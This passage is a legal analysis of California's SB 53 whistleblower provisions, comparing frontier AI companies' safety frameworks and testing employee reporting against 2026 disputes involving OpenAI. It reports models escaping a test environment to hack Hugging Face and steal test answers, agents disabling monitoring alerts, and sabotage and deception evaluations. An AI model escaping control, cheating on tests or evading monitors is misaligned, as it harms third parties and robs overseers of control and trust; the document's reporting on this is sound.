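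The most important clauses determine what happens when a model reaches a capability that the company considers dangerous. The table compares the five companies on this point. Meta's entry is based on the description of its 2025 framework in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Meta has since updated that framework. The 2026 comments come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded AI companies on evidence available up to 3 June.

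| Company and document | Condition for deployment | What an employee could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (voluntary) | For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons: "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Whether the company weakened or removed a protection |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (separate from its SB 53 framework) | Safeguards at the "High" level; leadership has the "ability to override the Safety Advisory Group", according to the Future of Life Institute | Whether the group gave its advice and who overrode it |
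| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Unclear which internal body can halt deployment" independently of executives, according to the Future of Life Institute | Little, unless the framework assigns the decision to someone |
| Meta, 2025 framework | "Do not release" at the high threshold; "stop development" at the critical one | Whether Meta released a model after rating it high |
| xAI, 2025 framework | No deployment above 50 per cent on MASK, according to Gallagher | The score and the release date |

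ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards including filters on dangerous outputs, limits on who can use the model without those filters, and security for the model's weights. Anthropic says the details may change but the protections will stay at least as strong. If this commitment were in an SB 53 framework, an employee could report the removal of a filter as a breach, but the company might answer that a different safeguard made up for it.

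Meta's 2025 wording is the bluntest, but applying it requires a judgement about the model. A model reached the high threshold if it gave significant help towards a catastrophe, and the critical threshold if it could uniquely enable one. The framework defined these thresholds in words rather than test scores, so an employee would usually need to know how Meta had rated the model. If Meta rated it moderate and she disagreed, her position would be much like that of an employee contesting a delegated decision.

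The xAI threshold is the easiest to check but covers only one kind of behaviour. METR notes that xAI relied on numerical benchmarks much more heavily than most companies. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that xAI's measures against loss of control did not correspond to its threshold. The institute's reviewers concluded in 2026 that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision. This is hard to reconcile with Gallagher's account of the 2025 rule. The reviewers may have been looking at a later version, or they may have given the rule little weight because xAI had released a model that failed the test.

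### Why loose wording reduces exposure

A company can protect itself by promising little and by wording its promises vaguely, because an employee can report a missed deadline much more easily than a failure to act "regularly" or "appropriately".

Before SB 53, Anthropic's policy required it to evaluate its models every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a log of changes to the policy that the delay had allowed its staff to do better work and created minimal risk. The company extended the interval to six months. If that policy had been an SB 53 framework, any employee could have reported the three-day delay as a violation, and the Attorney General could have sought a penalty. A company that had promised only "regular" evaluations would have had no missed deadline to disclose.

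Definite consequences can also distort the judgements that trigger them. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy in 2026, wrote that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher quotes him. Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while competitors continued. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

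On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. If a framework imposed a strict duty at such a threshold, an employee might find that the company had complied by deciding that its model had not reached it.

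Ambiguity also helps a company after a dispute has begun. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly by calling the wording of its Preparedness Framework ambiguous, although two outside critics concluded that it was not.

A developer can also reduce its legal exposure by keeping detailed promises in a voluntary policy rather than in its compliance framework. Gallagher, whose article advocates stronger regulation, argues that Anthropic's framework is far thinner than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic describes the framework more favourably, as an explanation of its approach to safeguards, weight security and incident response.

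There is also an innocent reason for having two documents, which is that the Responsible Scaling Policy has left out radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations since February 2026 and so could not serve as a complete SB 53 framework. That does not explain why the compliance framework is less definite on the risks that both documents cover.

The Act's penalty is too small to explain much of this behaviour at companies of this size. An official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it far more through lawsuits, lost contracts and lost political support.

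### What favours precise wording

Some of the pressure for precision comes from other laws. Kodama and Chen report that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 does. The EU's Code of Practice requires a company to specify which kinds of attackers its security is meant to stop, and to have independent outsiders evaluate a new frontier model unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

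A company that wrote one document for all three jurisdictions would have to meet the strictest standard, and its California employees could then rely on the extra detail. But a company can also put that detail in a separate document. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its SB 53 framework, but for the EU it is only a public summary of a longer document. A promise that appears only in the longer document would probably not be part of the California framework.

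Precise wording can help a company defend itself. If its framework requires four named tests and it has the results of all four, it can fully answer a complaint that it did not test enough. A promise of "appropriate testing" gives the company more freedom but is easier to dispute, because a knowledgeable employee may reasonably believe that the testing was not appropriate.

Reputation also favours precise commitments, but less consistently. The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic B- for its safety framework, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C- and xAI D. It criticised the industry's frameworks for "weak teeth" and recommended measurable thresholds to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so a company that wants a better grade has a reason to be definite. But abandoning a definite promise attracts more criticism than abandoning a vague one, so a company that never made definite promises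 may suffer less than one that made them and then abandoned them.

Customers may also want precise commitments. A hospital choosing a model can ask whether the developer ran a named test, but it learns little from a promise to take safety seriously. But there is little sign that customers' demands have shaped the frameworks. Anthropic's reasons for its 2026 rewrite concerned competitors and the pressure on its own assessments.

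California could require more precise frameworks. Ziosi and her co-authors list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state must make in implementing the Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, criticises the Act for lacking a systematic check on compliance. Without such a check, employee reports are one of the few ways to discover a breach, and they are less effective when employees cannot test a framework's wording against the facts.

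### How the frameworks changed in 2026

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company loosening its commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which removed that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the old wording implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make its models safe enough.

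The pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund note that a footnote had always allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards in some circumstances, and that this exception later applied if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.4 keeps a narrow form of the pledge. If Anthropic has a model capable of dramatically accelerating AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment "as needed" until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

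The rewrite also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop hostile states from stealing model weights, from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would set the pace. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to a more positive view. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company would not keep, and they noted that existing safeguards stayed in place. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

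The new policy gives employees more to check and is easier to break in small ways, but it also allows much more. The old promise depended on whether risks were "acceptable", which the company judged for itself. The new version replaces that promise with procedures, including Risk Reports at set intervals and notices to the board. An employee can tell whether a report appeared on time, but Anthropic may report on time that the risk is high and go ahead anyway.

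None of this changed Anthropic's SB 53 framework. The company had already placed the pause pledge outside the Act's duty to comply, so it did not have to follow the 30-day procedure for publishing changes to a framework. Before the Act took effect, Anthropic had written that the law ensured companies could not abandon safety commitments "quietly". Anthropic did publish its reasons for abandoning the pledge, but it did so by choice.

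Later versions of the policy made smaller changes. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automated AI research and stated that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. An employee could easily tell whether the company had refused such a request. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for help with new chemical or biological weapons.

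The AI Safety Index found a similar pattern more widely. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause, and the reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". Yet those four companies and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Google DeepMind had added manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend) and internal use of models, while Meta had described its threats in more detail. The panel favours stricter safety measures, and one of its seven reviewers founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. But its finding that frameworks have grown longer as their promises to stop have weakened fits Anthropic's own documents.

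OpenAI asked California for stronger rules in August, after the Hugging Face hack, but the request did not itself change the company's framework. An employee who wants to report how OpenAI ran its tests in July would need to compare its conduct with the framework it published in May, not with any revision it makes in response to the hack.

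## When an employee's belief is reasonable: two disputed cases

An employee who reports a danger or a violation can be wrong and still have legal protection. Sections 1107.1 and 1102.5 both require only "reasonable cause to believe", and courts will probably give the phrase the same meaning in both. LawAI notes that this standard has a reputation for favouring whistleblowers.

Two 2026 disputes over OpenAI's models are useful tests of the standard. In each, outsiders claimed that the company had broken its own safety rules, and its employees could have made the same claim.

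### What "reasonable cause to believe" requires

In *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998), an inspector complained to his managers that their company was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection. The California Supreme Court said that an employee need not prove an actual violation of law, and that "reasonably based suspicions" are enough. The inspector sued for wrongful discharge under the common law, but courts have since applied the same standard to section 1102.5.

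The employee's belief must be reasonable about both the facts and the law. Federal courts applying section 1102.5 have required the suspicion to have a legal foundation, such as a statute or regulation (for example, *Fitzgerald v. El Dorado County*, 2015).

An employee does not have to cite the rule she believes was broken when she makes a report. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a deputy district attorney told his supervisors that the evidence did not support a murder prosecution. He did not name a law that they were violating, but the California Court of Appeal let his whistleblower claim go ahead, because prosecuting someone without probable cause can violate the right to due process.

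A mistake about the law can be reasonable if the rule's wording can support the employee's interpretation, but a belief in a rule that does not exist is much harder to defend. The table shows how this applies to an employee of a large frontier developer whose framework promises a safety test "before every release".

| What the employee believes | What is true | Does she have reasonable cause to report a violation? |
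|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran the test, because the results are missing from her team's files | Another team ran it and kept the results | Probably |
| "Every release" includes minor updates | The company meant only new models | Probably, unless she knew what the company meant |
| California bans the release of any dangerous model | SB 53 contains no such ban | No, though she may be able to make a danger report |
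| Nothing in particular; she knows the test took place but reports that it did not | The test took place | No |

The employee's protection depends on what she knew when she made the report. She keeps it even if an investigation later clears the company, but a wild guess that turns out to be right is not protected. Two employees who make the same report can therefore have different rights. For example, a colleague who helped write the promise and remembers that everyone agreed to exclude minor updates would have less reason to call the omission a violation.

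Section 1107.1(a) does not mention the employee's motive, so a well-founded report by someone who resents her manager qualifies. The recipient's prior knowledge of the problem does not disqualify a report either. The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023) that, under section 1102.5, an employee can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it.

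Some violations are failures to act, which an employee may find hard to establish. LawAI gives the example of a critical safety incident that the developer did not report to the state. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company made no report, but such reports are confidential. She has good cause if the people responsible admit to her that they sent nothing, but a much weaker case if she has merely heard nothing. LawAI expects this to give companies a reason to tell their staff when they have reported an incident.

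### The lower standard for anonymous internal reports

Large frontier developers must provide an internal channel for covered employees to report concerns anonymously. Under section 1107.1(e)(1), as FindLaw publishes it, an employee may use this channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information indicates a danger or a violation. Good faith means an honest belief, even if the grounds for it are poor. "Indicates" may also be a lower standard than "discloses", the word used in the ban on retaliation.

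A low standard suits an internal channel because the company's specialists can check a weak warning with little effort, and an employee who first had to work out whether a court would find her belief reasonable might wait too long to report.

But an employee who meets only the lower standard has no protection under section 1107.1(a) if the company finds out who she is. LawAI calls this a problem of inconsistent belief standards. For example, a safety researcher might notice foreign words in a model's written reasoning and become convinced that the model is hiding messages. She might then report this through the channel without opening her colleagues' analysis, which traces the words to a harmless fault. The Act allows her to make this report, but if the company identifies her and dismisses her for it, the company can argue that she lacked reasonable cause and so has no retaliation claim.

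She could answer that the Act requires a "reasonable" process for anonymous reports, and that a company does not provide one if it identifies and fires the people who use it. On this view, the firing violates subdivision (e) itself. The Act allows employees to recover attorney's fees for a violation of any part of section 1107.1, and courts must construe it liberally.

The company would reply that the Legislature put the ban on retaliation in subdivision (a) and attached the higher standard to it, which is the more natural reading of the text. The researcher's argument has merit, but an employee deciding whether to send a report would be taking a risk by relying on it. The researcher would be safer if she first checked the evidence readily available to her and recorded why it did not resolve her concern.

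### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). The framework reserves that level for models that remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks.

The classification was a precaution. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three of its tests, which measured whether a model could find and exploit security flaws, do so consistently, and complete a whole operation on a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards against misuse by customers.

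The Preparedness Framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment in a High model that OpenAI uses internally. They are meant for cases where the model deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its capabilities. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

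OpenAI had already addressed this point in the system card. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. It had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to clarify this in future versions.

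This defence also depended on whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that neither these results nor the judgement of internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, showed long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure, because its previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

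The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage challenges in one set of tests by Irregular, a security company.

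Several critics denied that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, wrote that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also found the wording clear. She points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

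### Whether an employee could have made the same claim

Suppose a security engineer at OpenAI had written to the Attorney General the day after the release to report that the company was using a High model internally without the safeguards its framework required. She would probably have been protected, whether or not OpenAI's reading of the framework was correct.

Her evidence about the facts would have been strong, because much of it came from the company. OpenAI had published the classification and disclosed that it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. Its Safety Advisory Group uses these reports to judge whether protections are sufficient.

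OpenAI's own note would have supported her reading of the clause. The company could hardly call that reading unreasonable after admitting that the words might give that impression. It could reply that it had published its intended meaning on 5 February, before she wrote. But an explanation in a system card does not amend a framework, and OpenAI had promised to change the wording later, so she was entitled to compare the company's conduct with the text in force.

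Her position would be weaker if she had known about the narrower meaning all along, for instance from attending the meeting where the company adopted the clause. It would be stronger if she had seen messages showing that managers first thought of the long-range autonomy condition when they realised the safeguards would not be ready.

OpenAI might also have argued that the Preparedness Framework was not its framework under SB 53, but it did not do so in its statement to Nolan. The Midas Project assumed that the Act made the Preparedness Framework binding. An employee who assumed the same in February would have had reasonable cause, unless the company had told its staff that a different document applied.

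A danger report would have been much harder to defend. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself outside the company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than earlier models it had tested, but Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage in a short, isolated exercise. Covert deception occurred, but rarely. A missing safeguard and a greater ability to do harm are reasons for concern, but by themselves they do not identify a specific danger of a catastrophe.

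Protecting the engineer would not make OpenAI liable. The Attorney General would have to prove that the company had broken its framework, not just that someone reasonably believed it had. If he did, an honest misreading of its own clause would not excuse OpenAI. The Act's good-faith exception applies to false statements, so it might excuse the company's public claim that it had complied, but not the breach itself.

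### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that they were trying to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents, which are copies of a model that act on their own, took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint California later filed.

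Several outside experts thought the models had reached "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. A model can meet the threshold in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- It finds previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and turns them into working attacks, without human help.
- It devises and carries out an entirely new strategy for attacking a well-defended target when a person has given it only a general goal.

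The consequence is severe because OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model seemed to have met the threshold, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the same conclusion, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and used several unknown flaws. But he thought the phrase "all severity levels" might require a model to exploit the most serious kind of flaw, one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

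OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the classification. It called the incident unprecedented and promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. It later described the attack as a "warning shot" and as evidence that capable agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). By November it said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and set up a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. These statements acknowledge the danger but do not settle whether the models in the July test were Critical.

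### Relying on one's own reading of a threshold

OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as High. An employee who thought that the models were Critical, and that development therefore had to stop, would have been disagreeing with the company's judgement.

Her belief could still be reasonable, but this depends first on who decides, under the framework, whether a model is Critical. According to the February system card, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership reviewed earlier models' results and decided that the models did not meet the High level. The company could argue that the duty to halt begins only when the same people decide that a model is Critical. The employee could answer that the framework defines the threshold by what a model can do, and that a company could otherwise avoid the duty by never deciding. If the framework expressly left the decision to the leadership, she would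 need evidence that they had skipped the procedure or ignored results. Otherwise, her own reading of the framework could give her reasonable cause.

The strength of her evidence would then matter more than her rank. Someone who had studied records of the attack would know which flaws the models had used and how well defended the targets were. A colleague who had only read the news could cite three experts, but one had doubts about the wording. Either employee would do better to rely on the second route to the Critical level because, in Nolan's description, the phrase about severity applies only to the first route. The company could still dispute whether the models' strategy was new or whether Hugging Face was well defended.

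She would also need reason to believe that OpenAI had broken the promise to halt. The wording that Nolan quotes requires the company only to have "specified" the standards before it resumes development, not to have the new safeguards in operation. OpenAI might have been able to specify the standards in a document within days. An employee who saw training continue in August would therefore need some reason to think that no such document existed.

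A report about the misalignment safeguards would be easier to support. In February, OpenAI had said that a High model needed them only if it also had long-range autonomy, and Johnston pointed out that the model that attacked Hugging Face clearly did. The company's own interpretation would now seem to require the safeguards, so an employee who knew they were missing would not have to defend her own reading. OpenAI could still say that a model under test was not in large-scale internal use, or that the safeguards existed and had failed. An employee who knew how widely the company was using the unreleased model could answer the first point.

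All these violation reports face a difficulty that did not exist in February. OpenAI had adopted its Frontier Governance Framework in May, and if the framework did not include the promise to halt, breaking that promise probably did not violate the Act.

An employee who mistook one document for the other might still have reasonable cause. Few engineers would know which clauses of the Preparedness Framework had become legally binding. Even press coverage was inconsistent. Nolan treated the framework as binding under SB 53 in her February article and called it a voluntary commitment in July. The mistake would be harder to excuse in a member of the governance team, or in anyone the company had clearly told which document applied. An employee could avoid most of this risk by reading the newer framework before reporting.

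### Whether the break-in supported a danger report

A covered employee could have avoided the dispute over documents by reporting the danger itself. The attack fits two kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, because the models escaped their developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack. OpenAI's statement that no human directed the agents would be strong evidence that the cyberattack was unsupervised.

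The difficulty is the size of the harm. The incident caused no reported deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests property damage of anywhere near $1 billion. But a danger report concerns what could happen, so the employee could treat the break-in as evidence that something worse was likely. She would need to explain how, and saying that OpenAI's agents were out of control would be too general. A report that the same models were still running in an environment with the same weakness, and could reach the systems of a hospital network or a payments company, would identify a cause and a possible catastrophe. Her belief about the scale would also have to be reasonable, which would be easier to show if the company's own assessments described comparable harm.

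An employee who spotted the problem before the attack might have had the most valuable information. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping from the test environment. If that is true, someone responsible for the tests could have warned the Attorney General while the harm was still avoidable. She might not have been able to point to a broken promise, since a poorly secured test environment does not in itself violate SB 53. Her protection would then have depended on whether a few escapes gave her reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe, a belief that became much easier to defend after July.

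The employee might also have suspected that OpenAI had failed to report a critical safety incident to OES. The break-in does not clearly qualify as one, because nobody is known to have been hurt, and leaving a test environment without permission may subvert the developer's controls without deceiving anyone.

A later disclosure fits the Act's deception category better. In October, OpenAI reported that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this outside a test designed to provoke it, an employee could reasonably suspect a critical safety incident. She would still need grounds to think that the incident had materially increased catastrophic risk and that the company had missed the 15-day reporting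 deadline.

### What the Attorney General has done

Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have taken public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Attorney General Bonta did act on the Hugging Face attack, announcing a formal investigation and, around the end of September, serving OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and invited anyone with information to come forward.

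On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also alleges that unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a considerable number of people. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

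OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Neither claim seeks penalties under SB 53, and press accounts of the complaint do not mention the Act. The state could still use a failure to follow a framework or a false safety statement to support its first claim, because a business practice is unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute, and SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. As of mid-November 2026, the Attorney General was not known to have sought SB 53's own penalty in any case.

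The choice of law affects what the state can win. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, a fifth of what SB 53 allows for a single serious breach, though a court could count differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices. SB 53 does not expressly provide for either remedy, which may be why Bonta relied on older laws.

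The public nuisance claim could matter more to employees than the money. If the court decides that careless testing of a dangerous model is a public nuisance, a report of the danger will also disclose a violation of law, and section 1102.5 could protect employees outside the covered group who report it. Even before a ruling, a company has a harder time calling an employee's belief unreasonable when the Attorney General has argued the same thing in court. This argument mainly helps employees who report after the lawsuit was filed, because an employee who reported in July has to rely on what she knew then.

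The lawsuit also shows why the state might need such reports. According to the Los Angeles Times, Bonta's office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". The office is again asking anyone with relevant information to contact it.

The public may soon learn whether employees have been reporting, because from 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that his office has reviewed (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). The requirement does not cover reports from other employees, such as a recruiter or an accountant who reported a developer breaking its framework under section 1102.5.

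## Where a report may go and what developers must provide

An employee who has good grounds for a report can still lose protection by sending it to the wrong person. Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who reports a danger or a violation to any of four recipients:

- the Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

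She may report to any of them. The Act does not require her to report inside the company first, or to wait for the company's answer before going to the state.

Other employees rely on the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024), which covers only violations of law but allows more recipients. It protects reports to any government agency, not just the Attorney General and federal authorities, and to any colleague who can investigate or correct the violation, whether or not that colleague is a covered employee. It also protects an employee who gives information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

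The table compares the two kinds of report, assuming that each meets the statute's other conditions.

| Recipient | Danger report by a covered employee | Violation report by any employee |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| Federal agency | Protected | Protected |
| OES | Not protected | Protected |
| Member of Congress | Uncertain | Uncertain, but protected if the employee gives information to a committee's inquiry |
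| The employee's manager | Protected | Protected |
| Compliance officer who is not a covered employee | Not protected, unless the officer has authority over the employee | Protected if the officer can investigate or correct the violation |
| Individual outside director | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Journalist or the public | Not protected | Not protected |

### State and federal recipients

Luskin asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the United States'. The answer hardly matters to an employee, because the United States Attorney General is a federal authority and can receive a report either way.

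OES is missing from the list of protected recipients, which is odd because developers must send their incident reports there. The bill's history probably explains the omission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version in which the Attorney General would have received the incident reports. Legislators later gave that job to OES but did not add it to the list.

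LawAI points out that an employee can still report a violation to OES under section 1102.5, because OES is a government agency. Any employee who knows that the company missed the 15-day deadline for an incident report may therefore tell OES. Before the deadline, however, there may be no violation to report.

The Act also requires OES to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. An employee could use it, but section 1107.1 would not protect her from dismissal for doing so. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. If the incident reveals a catastrophic danger, a covered employee would do better to report it to the Attorney General, who may pass her report to other state agencies.

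It is less clear whether SB 53 protects reports to Congress, because the Act does not define "federal authority". LawAI and Luskin both doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress. A company could argue that California's legislators would have named Congress if they had meant to include it, since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud, lists members and committees of Congress as well as federal agencies. The employee could answer that "authority" is a broader word than "agency", and that courts must construe SB 53 liberally. Her argument is stronger for a committee that can compel evidence than for a single member who cannot. If she also writes to the Attorney General, that report is protected, but the protection does not extend to her letter to Congress.

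### Recipients inside the company

An employee can report to a manager who already knows about the problem or caused it. This matters at an AI company because managers have often seen the test results before anyone complains.

The leading case concerned a bartender at an Orange County nightclub. In April 2014, she told the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He dismissed her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. The Court of Appeal held that she had not "disclosed" anything, because the owner already knew he had not paid her. The California Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Liu (2023), in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, reasoned that disclosing something can mean bringing it into the open, even if the listener already knows it. He added that section 1102.5 also protects reports to a colleague who can correct a violation, whether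 or not that colleague knows about it.

The ruling interpreted section 1102.5, but section 1107.1 also uses the word "disclosing" and has a similar list of internal recipients, so a court would probably apply the same rule to a danger report. A researcher who tells the head of safety that his decision to cancel a test is dangerous would then have made a disclosure, even though the head of safety knows more about the decision than she does.

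Section 1107.1 protects reports to fewer colleagues than section 1102.5 does, because the colleague must also be a covered employee. A compliance officer who deals only with expense fraud does not qualify, so a report of danger to him is unprotected unless he has authority over the person making it. An officer who handles reports about catastrophic risk has a good claim to be a covered employee, since that work is part of managing the risk. The colleague does not have to be senior. An evaluation researcher whose job is to find dangerous capabilities has authority to "discover" the problem, so a report to her may qualify.

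A chief executive who sits on the board has authority over every employee. An outside director is less clearly a protected recipient, because he is not normally an employee and usually cannot give orders to staff on his own, since the board controls the company collectively. An employee who wants the board to know would be safer writing to the whole board.

### Journalists and the public

SB 53's list of protected recipients does not include the public, although Luskin describes the Act as protecting covered employees who warn the public. LawAI notes that the Act does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. Section 1102.5 does not fill this gap, because its protection for reports to government agencies does not extend to reports to newspapers.

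If a researcher tells the Attorney General that a dangerous model is about to be released, SB 53 protects that disclosure. It does not protect a later disclosure of the same information to a journalist, even if she has heard nothing back and the release is a day away. EU law offers more protection. According to OpenAI's guidance for EU staff in its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it may protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act in time, or who reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The policy lists unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct for all staff.

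### Contracts and policies that block reports

Section 1107.1(a) bars a frontier developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Because the ban includes enforcement, it also applies to agreements that employees signed before 2026. Section 1107.1(b) bars a developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure that section 1102.5 protects, such as a report of unpaid wages to a state agency. Subsection (b) does not mention enforcement, so it may not apply to contracts signed before 2026.

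Other employees can rely only on section 1102.5, which forbids rules, regulations and policies that block reports but does not mention contracts. A company might argue that a confidentiality agreement with one recruiter is not a policy, but that argument is weak if the company gives the same agreement to everyone it hires.

These bans do not void confidentiality agreements. A developer can still forbid staff to give model weights to a competitor or test results to a newspaper, but it cannot use the same clause against a covered employee who sends the results to the Attorney General.

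It is less clear whether a clause "prevents" a report if it forbids disclosure to "any third party" and makes no exception for the authorities. The better view is that a developer should write the exception into the agreement. The company could argue that the law overrides the clause, so the clause prevents nothing. But an employee may not know that, and the law's ban would do little if a company could keep frightening language in its contracts as long as it never sued. The same reasoning applies to a rule that staff must ask the legal department before contacting a regulator. OpenAI's policy avoids this problem by telling staff that they need not notify the company before reporting to an outside authority.

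Non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, raise similar issues. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises employees of AI companies, OpenAI dropped these terms from new contracts after public criticism in May 2024. It also released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic removed the terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns. SB 53 does not require either company to go that far, because it does not protect public criticism. But it would forbid a developer from using such a clause to stop a covered employee from telling the Attorney General about a danger. A clause that took away her equity for making the report should also be invalid, since few people would feel free to report under that threat.

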